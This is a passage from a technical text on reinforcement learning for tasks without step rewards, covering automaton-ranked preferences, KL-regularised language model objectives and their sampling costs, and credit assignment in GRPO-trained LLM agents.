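If a designer can describe the task by an automaton, the automaton can supply both the memory and the comparisons that would otherwise come from people. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the automaton to rank trajectories, mainly by the number of subtasks completed in the right order and then by the distance to the next one. If a subtask counts for 100 and each cell of distance for −1, a robot that has fetched the coffee and is three cells from the office scores 97. A robot that is still one cell away from the coffee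 scores −1. *RLAF* uses the scores only to decide which trajectory is better. A reward model learns from these rankings, and the agent maximises the model's rewards on pairs of environment state and automaton state.

The designer no longer has to choose a reward for each transition of the automaton. But the automaton always ranks the better trajectory higher, so its rankings do not show how much better that trajectory is. The same is true of rankings from people who never err. Alinejad and colleagues prove that their agent becomes nearly optimal if the preferences are consistent, the reward model is expressive enough and the agent explores sufficiently.

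### Following the gradient

The score-function policy gradient from the first section works for any R(τ), with or without step rewards. Kar and colleagues use it to train the memory along with the policy. At each step, the agent draws a new memory state from probabilities that depend on its previous memory state, its last action and the latest observation. It then chooses an action based only on the new memory state. Memory updates enter the gradient formula the same way actions do, so the agent learns to store whatever raises its reward. On five tasks, this worked better than training the memory to predict future observations.

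They guarantee that, over K episodes, the average squared length of the gradient shrinks at a rate of about H^3.5/√K. Doubling the episode length H therefore requires 128 times as many episodes for the same bound. A policy with zero gradient can still be bad, as the two-bit example in the first section showed.

### Language models as decision processes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. If the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token, the dynamics are known and deterministic. Any reward on the finished text is Markovian in this state, because the full reward can be given at the last token and zero before it. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications of human feedback to language models compare clips of length one, treating a whole response as a single action. The reward model scores the complete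 text, which doesn't require assuming that its quality is a sum over tokens.

Planning is no easier, though, because two different texts never lead to the same state, so the states form the history tree again. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 strings of three tokens and about 10^2,349 strings of 500 tokens. Backward induction would have to go through all of them.

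Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, typically the one that training started from. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this objective. For a single prompt and responses y, it is

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

KL(π, π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero if the two distributions are equal, and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

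The best policy has a simple formula. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = π*. So π* is optimal for every R, whether or not R is additive.

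Suppose a reference model generates strings of two random bits, the reward is 1 for 11 and 0 for any other string, and β ≈ 0.455, so that exp(1/β) = 9. Then 11 has a weight of 9 and the other three strings have a weight of 1 each, so π* produces 11 with probability 9/12 = 75%.

The formula applies to whole responses, but the model has to choose one token at a time. For a prefix p, let Z(p) be the average of exp(R(y)/β) over the reference model's completions of p. The optimal probability of token a after p is

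π*(a | p) = π_ref(a | p) · Z(pa) / Z(p)

In the example, Z is 3 before the first bit, 1 after a first bit of 0, and 5 after a first bit of 1. The optimal policy therefore starts with 1 with probability 0.5 × 5/3 ≈ 83%. Z(11) = 9, so the second bit is then 1 with probability 0.5 × 9/5 = 90%. The probability of 11 is the product of the two, 75%, as it should be.

The quantity β log Z(p) is a value for the prefix p, just as V_h(s) is a value for the state s. Sampling from π* token by token requires this value for every prefix the model reaches. Each value is an average over all possible completions, and if a few very rare completions dominate that average, a modest number of samples will miss them. No shortcut works for every reward, because sampling from π* is as hard as satisfiability. For example, if R is 1 only for the 20-bit strings that satisfy a formula, the reference is random and β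 = 1/20, then a sample from π* satisfies the formula with more than 99% probability if any string does.

### The price of a rare response

Without prefix values, one can search for a good response by sampling from the reference model. If the model produces a good response with probability p, finding one takes 1/p attempts on average, or a million if p is one in a million. A policy gradient method has the same difficulty if only good responses earn a reward, as in the hidden string example.

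Rejection sampling draws from π* exactly by generating responses from the reference model and discarding most of those with low rewards. In the two-bit example, it always keeps 11 and keeps each other string with probability 1/9. It keeps a third of all draws, so it needs three draws per sample on average. This equals the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y), here 0.75/0.25 = 3. Foster and colleagues call this largest ratio the coverage coefficient C.

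If one response earns 1 and all others earn 0, C is approximately the smaller of 1/p and exp(1/β). When p is one in a million, C is about 998,000 for β = 0.05 but only 21,600 for β = 0.1. C is smaller for β = 0.1 because even the optimal policy then produces the rewarded response only about 2% of the time.

Foster and colleagues proved that this sampling requirement is unavoidable for algorithms that can find responses only by sampling from the base model or from reweighted versions of it. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs on the order of C samples, or a number exponential in 1/β if that is smaller, unless it queries the rewards of a sizeable share of all possible responses. The amount of reward data can still be small. Their own algorithm draws many responses but queries a reward only when a response's features differ enough from those of earlier responses, and its number of reward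 queries does not depend on C.

These results assume that the logarithm of π*(y)/π_ref(y) is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of features. Under a further complexity assumption, Foster and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can be efficient in both data and computing time if it explores only with policies of this form. To be efficient in both, an algorithm needs extra sampling and filtering when it generates responses, not just a different training loss.

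Prefix values could greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose the reward is 1 for a single hidden string of 20 bits, the reference model plays random bits, and β is very small. The optimal policy makes each correct bit twice as likely, so it makes the complete string 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. Finding the string by sampling complete strings from the reference model therefore takes about a million attempts. A sampler given the value of every prefix could redraw each bit until it was right, which takes about 40 draws. Foster and colleagues' second algorithm needs an amount of computation that depends on the ratio per token. It requires prefix values that are linear in known features, apart from a shift that does not affect the choice of token, and the ability to restart from earlier prefixes.

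A good base model reduces the computation needed to find a good response by raising p, the probability that a sampled response is good. But the search still grows exponentially with the number of steps in a task where each additional step halves p.

### Agents that receive one score per episode

Language models increasingly work as agents that alternate between writing, calling tools and reading the results. The state is still the full history, and training often uses a single score for the whole trajectory τ. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the last token the agent writes receives this score, R(τ), and every earlier token receives zero.

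In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the update makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes this setting with a score of 0 or 1 per attempt. If each of eight attempts has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the group then provides no training signal. When one attempt succeeds, basic GRPO gives every action in it the same credit, including mistakes that the agent later corrected.

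*TRACE* (2026) therefore estimates credit for each turn from the history up to that point, and *VETTA* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate values for both turns and tokens. Like Z(p), these estimates assign a value to an unfinished history, but they are learned from sampled trajectories, so they may be inaccurate for rare ones.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared agents before and after training with GRPO. On a programming task, the trajectory reward rose by 0.331 during training while the average score of individual steps fell by 0.097. They then put both versions of a model in the same situations and compared their next actions:

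| Task | Trained agent's action better | The same, after an inserted error | Success after the error, trained | Success after the error, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 46.8% | 67.3% | 38.5% | 22.9% |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 42.8% | 65.7% | 51.3% | 38.6% |

Training mainly improved how well the agents recovered from errors. Recovery takes time, and the trained agents' advantage shrank or reversed when they had only a few turns.

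The lower step scores do not necessarily mean that the agents made worse decisions. In the programming task, a step's score is the share of tests that its code passes, so a failed attempt that exposes a bug scores badly even if it helps later. For the frozen lake, Zhu and colleagues used backward induction to calculate exact values for an agent that plays perfectly from then on. A policy gradient instead favours actions that work well given how the agent will actually behave afterwards, including its mistakes, and a cautious route can be better for an agent that often makes them.

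The trained agents also solved more tasks than the base model when both could make several attempts and only one had to succeed. Zhu and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to the difference between coverage per token and coverage of whole responses. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions probabilities fairly close to those it assigned to its own actions. But the trained agent's successful trajectories were, on a geometric average, about e^228 ≈ 10^99 times as likely under the trained model as under the base model. That figure overstates how rare success was before training, because it refers to particular texts and the base model may succeed by writing many others. The comparison over several attempts is more direct evidence that training made new solutions reachable in practice.

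Adding exact step values as extra rewards made the agents on the frozen lake more reliable with few turns. On a tool-use benchmark without such values, methods that estimate credit for individual steps did no better than GRPO with few turns. Zhu and colleagues instead keep the single score but vary the number of turns allowed during training, which improved results across turn limits and reduced the decline in step scores.
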